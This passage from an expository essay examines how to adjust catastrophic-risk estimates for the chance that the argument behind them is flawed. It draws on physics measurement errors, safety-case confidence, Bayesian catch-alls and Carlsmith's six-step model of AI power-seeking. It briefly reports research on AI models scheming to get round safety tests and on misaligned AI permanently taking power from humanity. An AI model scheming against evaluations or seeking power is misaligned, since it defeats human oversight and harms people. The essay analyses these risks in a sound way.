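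| Type of measurement | Result above 2 | Result above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Results above 2 are a few times too common, and results above 5 are between 35,000 and 200,000 times too common. Stated uncertainties are therefore a fair guide to ordinary errors but very unreliable for extreme ones, which is a problem for any argument that reports a tiny probability. The cause of an error can be something nobody would think to look for. For five years, physicists measuring the mass of a particle called the Z boson at CERN's previous collider did not know that local trains were affecting their results. Current from the electric railway was leaking into the ground and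 flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

Bailey's rates include errors that the original scientists missed, which makes them more useful here than retraction counts. They still don't translate directly into q, since a measurement can be further off than its stated uncertainty allows without changing any conclusion. Bailey also included only quantities with at least five independent measurements. Nobody can repeatedly measure the probability of a one-off catastrophe, so a similar error in a risk estimate would usually go unnoticed.

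### Thirty steps

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument Dar and colleagues used to reach their risk bound for the Brookhaven collider. If each step independently has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.9999³⁰, so q is about 0.3%. The bound was 2 in a billion per year, so q is more than a million times larger.

An error rate of one in 10,000 is optimistic. At one in 1,000, the rate that Ord and colleagues inferred from hospitals, q is about 3%, and at one in 100 it is 26%. But some of these errors would be too small to make the argument flawed.

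Adding up the 30 chances also gives 0.3%. The chance of at least one error can never exceed this sum, however the errors are related. Multiplying the chances of success is exact only if the errors are independent. The two methods nearly agree when the chances are small, but not when they are large. If two steps each have a 30% chance of being wrong, q is 51% if the errors are independent, 60% if they never occur together, and 30% if they always do.

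### Adding up doubts in a safety case

Engineers who write safety cases face the same problem, since they support one main claim with many smaller ones. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on part of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which claimed that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within the next five days, and the developer to take the system offline within one more day.

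Barrett and colleagues gave these three stages probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for illustration, and added figures for four background assumptions, such as no time being lost between stages. Multiplying all seven gave about 20% confidence in the claim. The other method gave zero, because the doubts added up to more than 100%. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard, particularly for claims about the future, such as the claim that executives will switch off a system that makes money.

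They also estimated the probability that each of eight real objections to a published template for such a case would hold up. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, in place of human experts, and told them to answer as an economist, a policy analyst and so on. Each copy gave a probability and could revise it after receiving a summary of the other answers, for up to five rounds. The panel put seven of the objections at between 62% and 73%, including that developers have an incentive not to shut their systems down and that evaluators under pressure may bias the tests. It put the eighth, that models might scheme to get round the tests, at 19%.

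If any one of these objections is enough to defeat the case, q is at least 73%, because the chance that at least one objection holds can't be lower than the chance that the most likely one does. But this figure applies to a template whose known problems haven't been fixed, and Barrett and colleagues expect that further work would deal with most of them. The panel is also weak evidence. It was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 test questions, but its answers tended to be less extreme than theirs, so figures near the middle may partly reflect that tendency. Repeated runs gave similar answers, as expected when every expert is the same model.

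Both methods of combining the figures came from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who no longer recommend either for general use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, object that the resulting confidence falls as the argument gets longer, almost regardless of what the argument is. An engineer who adds a careful extra check can end up with a lower figure than one who didn't bother. They now choose the rule according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. Here is what different rules do with three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

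| How the claims support the conclusion | Rule | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each supports all of it, and they fail independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Each supports all of it, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each covers a separate part, such as one hazard | Take a weighted average | 85% with equal weights |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply conditional probabilities | 76.1% if these are 90%, 89% and 95% |
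| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All are needed, and their relation is unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | At least 55% |

So the same three figures can give a q anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. For more complicated relations, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which claims depend on which and how strongly. They also insist that engineers resolve any serious objection to the argument before quantifying the remaining doubt.

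Averaging has a weakness that critics Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had found in similar methods. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, though the system has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since confidence in each part should be lower than in the whole. A simpler answer is to divide the original claim's weight among the ten parts, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

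The new rules don't help with a chain such as the cyberattack example, where each stage depends on the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying was the right method there, and they get about 22% when they leave out the assumption about delays between stages. A decomposition has the same problem, because its result is reliable only if the estimates for all its steps are good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend the mixture formula for modelling the effect of being wrong about a safety case.

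### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander distinguishes the confidence *inside* an argument, which is the model's estimate, from the confidence *outside* it, which is the probability a reader should end up with. Some forecasters make the same distinction about their own work. In *Forecast betting odds* (2020), a blog post about a forecast of that year's US presidential election, the forecaster believes the published probabilities but adds that they are conditional on the model.

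Alexander's worst example of confusing the two is a creationist argument. Its author multiplied the chances of proteins coming together at random and concluded that the odds were 10⁴⁴⁷⁸²⁹⁶ to one that God had created the living cell. The multiplication may well have been correct, but the author wrongly assumed that cells could arise only by divine creation or by pure chance, and the odds made no allowance for that assumption being wrong.

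Not every tiny probability is suspect. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody could run a lottery if people were unable to predict probabilities below one in a million. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of airliners, whose critical systems must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show this. Engineers instead start with good reasons to think that the design has few or no serious faults, then add evidence from tests and from the first aircraft in service. The safety record suggests that they are right.

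Lotteries and airliners have well-understood mechanisms and long records. If a lottery's odds were badly wrong, people would soon notice from the number of winners. Even so, there is a small chance that the one-in-a-billion odds on Bob's ticket are wrong. Alexander points out that the organizers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways, which is probably more likely than one in a billion. A commenter adds that someone might have misheard "a million" players as "a billion".

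Global catastrophes have no such record, but there are partial substitutes. If a model also predicts smaller, more common disasters, Ord and colleagues suggest comparing those predictions with what happened. They also recommend having other people redo the calculations independently, and having a team of critics challenge the team that made the estimate.

### Doubts about doubts

The correction is also an argument, so it can be flawed too. Ord and colleagues calculated that even with a 90% chance of being flawed, the correction raises the risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million. But the 90% could also be wrong, so it is fair to ask where these corrections end.

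A reader who is unsure of q can use its average value. Suppose the reader thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. For a given f, the mixture is the same as if q were 5.05%. Doubting the even split just gives a different average. (If f would also be higher in the case where q is 10%, the reader should average the product qf instead.) The average is about half of 10% but about 50 times 0.1%, so a reader who is unsure about a very small q should usually use a larger one.

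Doubt about the method is harder to limit. A reader could give the correction a 90% chance of being wrong, return to the printed figure in that case, and then do the same with whatever weight remains. The weight on the corrected figure would fall from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, and after enough rounds the estimate would be back at the printed one in a billion. But each round needs a new reason to trust the printed figure, and the reader will eventually run out of reasons. The second doubt could just as well be about the first. If there is an even chance that the first doubt was misplaced, the estimate rises again to about one in two million.

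One commenter under *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* asks how to handle the possibility that Bayesian reasoning itself is mistaken, since nobody can use Bayesian reasoning to find out. Ord and colleagues admit that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a further argument. The question may have no good answer, but the doubt applies equally to all probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the published estimate to the corrected one.

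### Why q is high for an AI decomposition

Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk just multiplies the probabilities of six steps, so P(C) is close to 1. Flaws are more likely in the theory and the model. No established theory predicts what goals an AI system will acquire or how governments will react, so the probability at each step is largely a matter of judgement. The list of steps may also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence in a system requires a near-complete understanding of how it works. Nobody has that understanding of today's large AI models, let alone future ones.

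If the errors are independent, q can be one in a thousand only if each of the six estimates has at most about a one in 6,000 chance of being badly wrong. Even with instruments, physicists measuring constants don't come close to that, judging by the 7.8% in Bailey's data. If each estimate instead has a 10% chance of being too far off for the conclusion to hold, q is 47% if the errors are independent, 60% if they never occur together, and as low as 10% if they all have the same cause, such as an author who is too pessimistic about every step. At 5% per estimate, q ranges from 5% to 30%.

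The 5% and 10% are guesses, and they depend on how much precision the conclusion needs. Someone who only wants to know whether the risk is nearer 1% or 50% can tolerate fairly large errors, which lowers q. Even so, a q of one in a thousand is hard to justify, and a value in the tens of percent seems much more plausible.

If q is large, the correction can matter even for risks that aren't tiny, though Ord and colleagues thought it would hardly change them, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. With m at 10% and q at one in a thousand, the correction can add at most 0.09 percentage points, even if catastrophe is certain when the argument is flawed. With q at 30%, the estimate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on f.

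## What to assume if the argument is flawed: one number or a range

Analysts can check the argument behind m, and they can estimate q from how often similar arguments fail. The fallback f is harder to estimate because it is the probability of the catastrophe given a mistake that nobody has found. If analysts find the mistake, they can correct the argument and report a new m, but they still need f for any mistakes that remain.

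People who need a value for f anyway tend to use their estimate from before they saw the argument, or pick 50% to represent ignorance. They could instead report a range.

### None of the above

Philosophers of science ran into the same difficulty with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Calculating a theory's probability after an observation requires the probability of that observation under every possible theory, and nobody can list them all. The statistician G. A. Barnard raised this objection in a discussion published in 1962 and posted online as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested completing the list with a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the above".

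Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, explains why the extra entry doesn't solve the problem. Galileo saw that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon. The probability of seeing this was 1 if Copernicus was right that the planets circle the Sun, and 0 if Ptolemy was right that they circle the Earth. It was also 1 under Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Salmon then asks how probable the phases were if all three astronomers were wrong. He calls such questions "utterly intractable", because answering them would mean predicting the future history of science. Estimating f, the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is the same kind of problem.

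Salmon avoids the question by only ever comparing two theories. For theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E,

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = P(T₁) P(E | T₁) / [P(T₂) P(E | T₂)]

The catch-all changes the probabilities of both theories by the same factor, so it cancels out of their ratio. A scientist can use that ratio to choose between the theories, but it isn't enough to estimate a risk, because one theory can be a million times as probable as the other while both are almost certainly wrong.

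*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how this can happen. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she started out undecided, she should now think carelessness more than three million times as probable. She then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated and turn positive whatever they touch. If she had given this a probability of one in a thousand at the start, that probability would now be 86%, and her comparison of the two kinds of kitchen, though correct, would hardly matter.

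The philosopher John Earman described this as shaving a new theory off the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives an example from medicine, where a newly discovered disease becomes a separate possible cause of patients' symptoms. Risk analysts can do the same with flaws. An engineer who remembers that earthquakes can break dams can take earthquakes out of f and estimate their risk separately. Earman had doubts about the method, one being that it leaves less and less probability for later theories.

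Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, find the same problem in AI risk. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. To shrink the last group, they want teams to write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each one. American insurers already have to estimate their losses from a hypothetical dirty bomb in Atlanta, using a scenario that specifies the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some catastrophes will remain unimagined, and argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes.

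That is too pessimistic about f, because we can give an event a probability without listing the ways it could happen. Doctors who don't know what is causing a patient's fever can still use hospital records, if they exist, to count how many patients with unexplained fevers died. Similarly, f is the probability of a single event, averaged over all the possible flaws. For global catastrophes, however, nobody has a record of unexplained cases to count.

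### Going back to the earlier belief

Alexander's fallback for the election was what one would have said before seeing the model. Call this pre-argument belief p. It takes account of everything the reader knows apart from the argument. Suppose that a flawed argument carries no information about X, and that its being flawed doesn't either. A reader who learns that the argument is flawed is then back where they started, so f = p. The mixture becomes

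(1 − q)m + qp = p + (1 − q)(m − p)

On the right-hand side, the reader starts at p and moves a fraction 1 − q of the way to m. For example, the engineer put the risk from a dam at 10%, and a reader might have said 1%. If q is 30%, the reader moves 70% of the way from 1% to 10% and ends up at 7.3%.

However, flawed arguments are rarely worthless. The engineer may have made a serious mistake about floods and still be right that the dam is old and the town hard to evacuate. Suppose that a fraction w of the possible flaws leave the estimate roughly right on average, and the rest make the argument worthless. Then

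f = wm + (1 − w)p

which lies between m and p. If w is one half, f is 5.5% for the dam, and the mixture rises from 7.3% to 8.65%. Keeping f at 1% and halving q to 15% gives the same answer, but doing both would mix two standards of error.

Partial correctness helps much less when m is tiny. In the one-in-a-billion report, suppose p and q are both one in a thousand and nine out of ten flaws are harmless. This lowers f only to one in ten thousand, because the risk is still q for the remaining tenth of flaws. The mixture is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

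The fallback can also lie outside the range between the two numbers. If the usual mistake in dam calculations is to forget a way in which dams break, then learning that the calculation is flawed suggests the dam is riskier than calculated. In that case f could be 15%, even though the engineer said 10% and the reader would have said 1%.

It can be hard to estimate p. Most people first hear of strangelets from someone explaining why they are or aren't dangerous, so they have no earlier opinion to go back to. They can still estimate p from the rest of what they know. Salmon, borrowing from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, thinks this is how scientists judge new theories. They draw on varied information that they could never write out in full, and their prior probability is a rough summary of how it bears on the theory.

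### Karnofsky and the restaurants

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, relies on a summary of this kind when judging rough calculations of how much good a charity does. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) explains why, starting with a comparison of two restaurants. One averages 5 stars across three reviews, and the other averages 4.75 across 200. The second is clearly the safer choice despite its lower average.

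BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred of them scored 4.88. The score is the same mixture, with the share of imaginary reviews as q and the site average as f.

Karnofsky argues that a rough estimate of a charity's value should be moved towards a prior in the same way, and that rougher estimates should be moved further. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for the case where both the prior and the errors are normally distributed. The result is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance, so an estimate with a very large error has little effect on the average.

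Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed, and linked to his paper with Hillerbrand and Sandberg. Karnofsky answered that he had just argued against the paper's method, which is to pick a chance that one's whole framework is wrong and otherwise take the estimate at face value. His main example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause some enormous harm unless you hand over $10. Let V be the threatened harm, in units where 1 is the typical spread in the value of your own actions. If you are 99.99% sure that the threat is nonsense, you still expect a loss of 0.0001V, which the stranger can make as large as they like by naming a bigger V. If you instead treat the threat as an estimate whose error is as large as V, and your prior is centred on zero, Amodei's formula gives an expected loss of V/(V² + 1), which falls from about 0.1 for a threat of 10 to about 0.001 for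 a threat of 1,000.

Ord said that the paper's method was consistent with Bayesian probability but used a different prior, because a bell curve was wrong for such cases. Karnofsky thought that most of his own argument held without the bell curve.

The two methods are closer than this exchange suggests, because q can change when the conclusion is surprising. Suppose a reader thinks that 5% of the arguments on some subject are flawed, and that a fifth of the flawed ones conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, while only one in a thousand of the sound ones do. Then 91% of the arguments with that conclusion are flawed, so a reader who meets one should set q to 91%, not 5%. Keeping q at 5% for every conclusion is the mistake Karnofsky complained about, but the mixture formula doesn't require it.

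Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, rejects the view that uncertain risks should get low probabilities. The adjustment applies to estimates of how good an action is, and he doesn't recommend it for the probability of an event. He also objects to people who won't give any claim a probability below one in a million because they don't feel confident enough. If they applied this rule to two million claims of which only one can be true, their probabilities would add up to at least 200%. His work supports giving rough estimates less weight, but it doesn't provide a value for f.

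Critics doubt that there is a prior to return to. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst describes a typical attempt to find one. Asked for the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime, he thinks of one in 10,000, then one in 100, and settles on one in 1,000 as a compromise. Karnofsky says he can rarely make his adjustments by explicit calculation. The analyst finds this odd, since anyone who can draw their prior as a curve can do the calculation, and he suspects that Karnofsky's intuitions aren't a prior.

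Even people who write down a prior can get very different answers. David Barry, a commenter on the GiveWell post, started from a published estimate that one kind of treatment for parasitic worms saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. What a typical charity spends per life then depends on how much that cost varies among such charities, which nobody had measured. The typical cost is about $4,500 if the variation is a factor of 10,000, and $260 if it is a factor of 10.

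These objections are weaker when the pre-argument belief is about a well-studied event. Someone who knows how often dams of a certain type fail can say 1% and explain why. For an event like brain emulation, the most people can honestly say may be that one in a million seems too low and one in two seems too high.

### Fifty per cent

In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander says that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This seems reasonable for his example, "are bloxors greeblic?", since nobody has more reason to say yes than no. But the rule can give different answers to the same question. The probability that bloxors are both greeblic and flumptious is 50% if we treat this as a single question, but 25% if we treat it as two independent ones.

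The same thing happens with a catastrophe. Suppose that six things all have to go wrong before it can happen, and give each a 50% chance given the earlier ones. The probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Now suppose instead that six things all have to go right to prevent it, and give each of those a 50% chance. The probability of safety is 1.6%, so the probability of catastrophe is 98.4%. With a model estimate of 10% and q at 30%, the choice makes a large difference:

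| What gets 50% | Fallback (f) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Each of six steps needed for disaster | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| The outcome as a whole | 50% | 22% |
| Each of six conditions needed for safety | 98.4% | 36.5% |

An author explaining how disaster could happen will naturally list steps towards it, while someone making a safety case will list conditions for safety. If both claim ignorance about every item, the fallback depends on which of them wrote the list.

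Insisting on 50% for the outcome doesn't help, because it implies definite opinions about the steps leading to it. If disaster needs six steps and has a 50% chance overall, the steps must have an average probability of about 89% each. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a catastrophe within ten years, and also 50% to the same catastrophe within a hundred, has also ruled out its first happening in the last ninety.

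Alexander wrote his post against a different misuse of ignorance, which he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. This is the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee what AI would do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. Cowen called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

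He asks the reader to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium, convert everyone to their religion or kill everybody. Counting the possible outcomes doesn't give the risk, because they are not equally likely. If it did, a list of a hundred harmless outcomes and one fatal one would put the risk at about 1%, and adding another hundred harmless ones would roughly halve it. Cowen is right that any detailed story of AI killing everyone is improbable, but so is any detailed story of things going well. The value of f has to cover all the bad stories together, including those nobody has written.

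In the mixture, the safe uncertainty fallacy amounts to raising q and implicitly setting f to zero. Someone who thinks an argument for a 50% risk is worthless should replace the 50% with f, and the argument's failure doesn't make f zero. Alexander's other example is the early claim that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't spread.

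The opposite inference is just as bad. A person who rejects a careful argument for safety and then sets f to 50% because its true value is unknown has not found any evidence of danger.

### Letting the fallback run from zero to one

If no single value of f can be defended, one can try them all. The mixture is lowest when f is 0 and highest when f is 1, so it runs from

(1 − q)m to (1 − q)m + q

This range is exactly q wide, whatever the value of m, and always contains the model estimate. For example, an m of 10% and a q of 30% gave the earlier range of 7% to 37%.

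Researchers in several fields have derived the same range. In robust Bayesian statistics, analysts test how far a conclusion depends on the exact probabilities they started from. One way is to replace their distribution P with the set of all distributions of the form (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can be any distribution. They call this ε-contamination, and it gives the range above when ε = q. Peter Walley, a statistician who worked with lower and upper probabilities instead of single ones, called it a linear-vacuous mixture, where "linear" refers to the ordinary probabilities in P and "vacuous" to the part that allows any value from 0 to 1. Glenn Shafer, a founder of a mathematical theory of evidence, derived the range by considering unreliable sources. If a source has reliability 1 − q, Shafer multiplies each of its probabilities by 1 − q and assigns the remaining q to "don't know".

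Wenmackers and Romeijn also use a range for the catch-all, but they follow Shimony in leaving its prior probability open too. This works for them because they only want to compare theories that scientists have already thought of. Doing the same in a risk estimate would mean leaving q open, and if q and f can both be anything from 0 to 1, so can the estimate.

Engineers who assess safety software mostly want the upper end of the range. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, start from cases such as the Boeing 737 MAX, where a careful safety assessment was badly wrong. They use the mixture with f set to the highest value the assessor considers possible. That may be 1, as in the earlier bound for reactor software, but some assessors can defend a lower limit. For example, an assessor might be 99% confident in a claimed failure rate of one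 in a billion, and believe the rate could be no worse than one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The bound is then about one in 100,000. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend this approach by searching a collection of Bayesian problems for the worst-case answer.

### Lohn's triplets

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends ranges of this kind to policymakers. It introduces them with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3 from the sides you have seen, but the other three could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower number Belief and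 the higher one Plausibility.

Lohn describes the risk of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. If an expert puts the risk at 20% and admits no ignorance, the numbers are [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who considers this expert only 30% reliable multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Belief in catastrophe is then 6%. Its plausibility, which is 1 minus the certainty that it won't happen, is 76%.

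With an m of 20% and a q of 70%, the mixture gives a range of 6% to 76%. The lower end is 0.3 × 20%, and the upper end adds q to that.

Lohn also converts the three numbers back into a probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two. Here that gives 0.06/0.30, or 20%. This is the expert's own figure, even though the analyst judged the expert to be 70% unreliable. In terms of the mixture, this conversion sets f equal to m, which is hard to justify if the argument is flawed. A fallback of 1% would give 6.7%, and a fallback of 50% would give 41%.

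Triplets can clarify some disagreements. In a forecasting study that Lohn mentions, two groups gave probabilities of 0.1% and 25% for an AI catastrophe. Mathematically, both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried group claimed to know very little. Asking each group how strong the evidence is on either side would show whether this is so.

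Combining several experts raises problems that don't arise with a single discounted argument. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% count as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they count as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the experts and rescales what is left, giving 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a range from 3% to 32%. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and warns that after combining conflicting evidence, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be bounds on a probability.

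### When the range is too wide

A range from 7% to 37% can be enough to act on. Suppose the town below the dam should install sirens if the risk is above 5% and rebuild the dam if it is above 20%. The council can order the sirens without settling on a value for f, because the whole range is above 5%. It can't decide whether to rebuild the dam, because 20% lies inside the range.

If the council always used the upper end to be safe, its estimate would never be below q, however small m is. Judging a collider by Johnson's ceiling on the risk has the same problem. Always using the lower end has the opposite fault, because it assumes there is no risk if the argument is flawed.

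Coverage Critic quotes Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks people must turn all their uncertainty into a single degree of belief before they can act. The analyst thinks ignorance doesn't have to become a probability. Soares is right that the council can't avoid choosing. If it leaves the dam alone, it acts as though the risk were below 20%. But the council can make that choice without a good reason to put the risk at 19%, and announcing that figure would mislead the town.

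Here too, people may read an upper bound as an estimate. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures for AI catastrophe may lead to more aggressive policy. But a Plausibility of 76% means only that the evidence against a catastrophe is weak, and the figure would be nearly as high if nobody had given a reason to expect one.

The best remedy is to find reasons that narrow the range for f. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example from aviation. Suppose that 90% of new, certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10% have one on one flight in a hundred. Passengers on a new model then accept a risk of up to about one in a thousand per flight. If the engineers also have a backup claim that other facts about the aircraft keep the risk below one in 10,000 even when the main claim of one in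 ten million is wrong, the bound drops to about one in 100,000, a hundred times lower. Regulators like to see such backup claims, though they would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

A backup claim can also be wrong. If it has a 5% chance of being wrong when the main claim is wrong, and nothing is known about the case where both are wrong, the bound goes back up to 0.5%, nearly all of it from that case. Bishop and colleagues therefore suggest a series of claims, each weaker than the one before and more likely to be true.

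A defended range for f narrows the mixture's range at both ends. If f lies between a and b, the mixture's range has a width of q(b − a) instead of q. Suppose the record of similar dams rules out an f below 1%, and a survey of the valley rules out one above 40%. If m is 10% and q is 30%, the mixture's range shrinks from 7%–37% to 7.3%–19%. That is enough for the council to know that it shouldn't rebuild the dam, even without a single number.

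### Tests for a fallback

A fallback has to be about the same event as m, with the same deadline. The available figures often cover different periods, and a constant risk of 0.1% per year comes to about 1% over ten years and 7% over seventy-five. The figures can also define the event differently. If m is the probability that everyone dies, a fallback based on how often disasters kill a tenth of the population will be too high.

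The fallback estimate, f, also has to be conditional on the argument being flawed. Suppose a forecaster gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 20% if it is (m) and 2% if it isn't (f). The forecaster's overall probability is then 11%. Someone who finds this figure, perhaps in a survey, and uses it as f will get 15.5%, which is too high because the 11% already includes the argument and the mixture counts it again. To get f from this forecaster, one would have to ask what probability they would give if the argument failed.

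The fallback can't come from the argument it is meant to replace. If the engineer's flood model is wrong, a second estimate from the same model is probably wrong too, even if another engineer calculates it. The accident record of similar dams doesn't depend on the model, so it can still be used if the model is wrong. A belief from before the reader saw the argument meets this condition only if the reader can set the argument aside, which is difficult for someone who has been persuaded by it for years.

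Finally, anyone who proposes a fallback has to give reasons that others can examine. An intuition is acceptable if it is labeled as one, as Karnofsky proposes to do with his. Anyone who relies on a past frequency has to explain why AI belongs with the cases it counts. Alexander points out that about a hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0% from the next one. But in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100% from creating something smarter than ourselves.

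## Flaws in a chain of steps to AI catastrophe, and which way each pushes

Flaws in an estimate of AI risk can make it too low or too high, so the right fallback depends on which flaws the estimate probably has. Carlsmith's six-step decomposition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good example to examine because other researchers have criticized it in detail and Carlsmith has answered them.

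### Carlsmith's six steps

In the catastrophe, AI systems permanently take power from almost all of humanity by 2070, against people's intentions, and so destroy most of the future's potential value. Carlsmith considers only systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what having power would do for them. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. In this section, a system is misaligned if problems with its objectives lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

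| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
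| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and doesn't put much weight on it. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%. Treating the first two steps as certain would account for most of that increase, since the probabilities of the other four multiply to 9.9%. Companies now spend heavily on building AI agents, so a reader today might well consider those two steps nearly certain.

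When Carlsmith chose the numbers behind the 5%, he tried to allow for two general doubts, namely that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it. To the extent that he succeeded, the 5% already includes part of the correction, and a reader who adjusts for the same doubts will count them twice. The examples below ignore this and take m to be 5.1%.

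### Missing routes and missing obstacles

The product is the probability that all six steps happen, but the same catastrophe could happen without one of them. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In about 95% of futures, at least one step doesn't happen. If 2% of those futures still end in the catastrophe, the total rises from 5.1% to 7%.

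Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also expects some catastrophes in which one of the conditions fails in a weird or surprising way. Carlsmith replies that such cases probably make up much less than half of the risk. His chain also leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves. This omission would be a flaw if a reader took 5% as the total risk from AI, but it isn't one in an estimate of the catastrophe he defined.

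An overlooked obstacle has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. The fifth step should cover anything that could stop a trillion-dollar disaster from growing, but forecasters can't allow for an obstacle they haven't thought of. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, makes this point about a different estimate. In Dung's example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, and none could take over because the others would stop it. If such a standoff had a 30% chance of holding, and the forecaster who gave the fifth step 40% had overlooked it, the step should be 28%, which lowers the total to 3.6%.

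### Judging a step as if the earlier ones had not happened

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages and given Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four of them. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have left him with a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* says that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance. Silver's more likely mistake was assuming that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only a 50% chance of passing each of the others.

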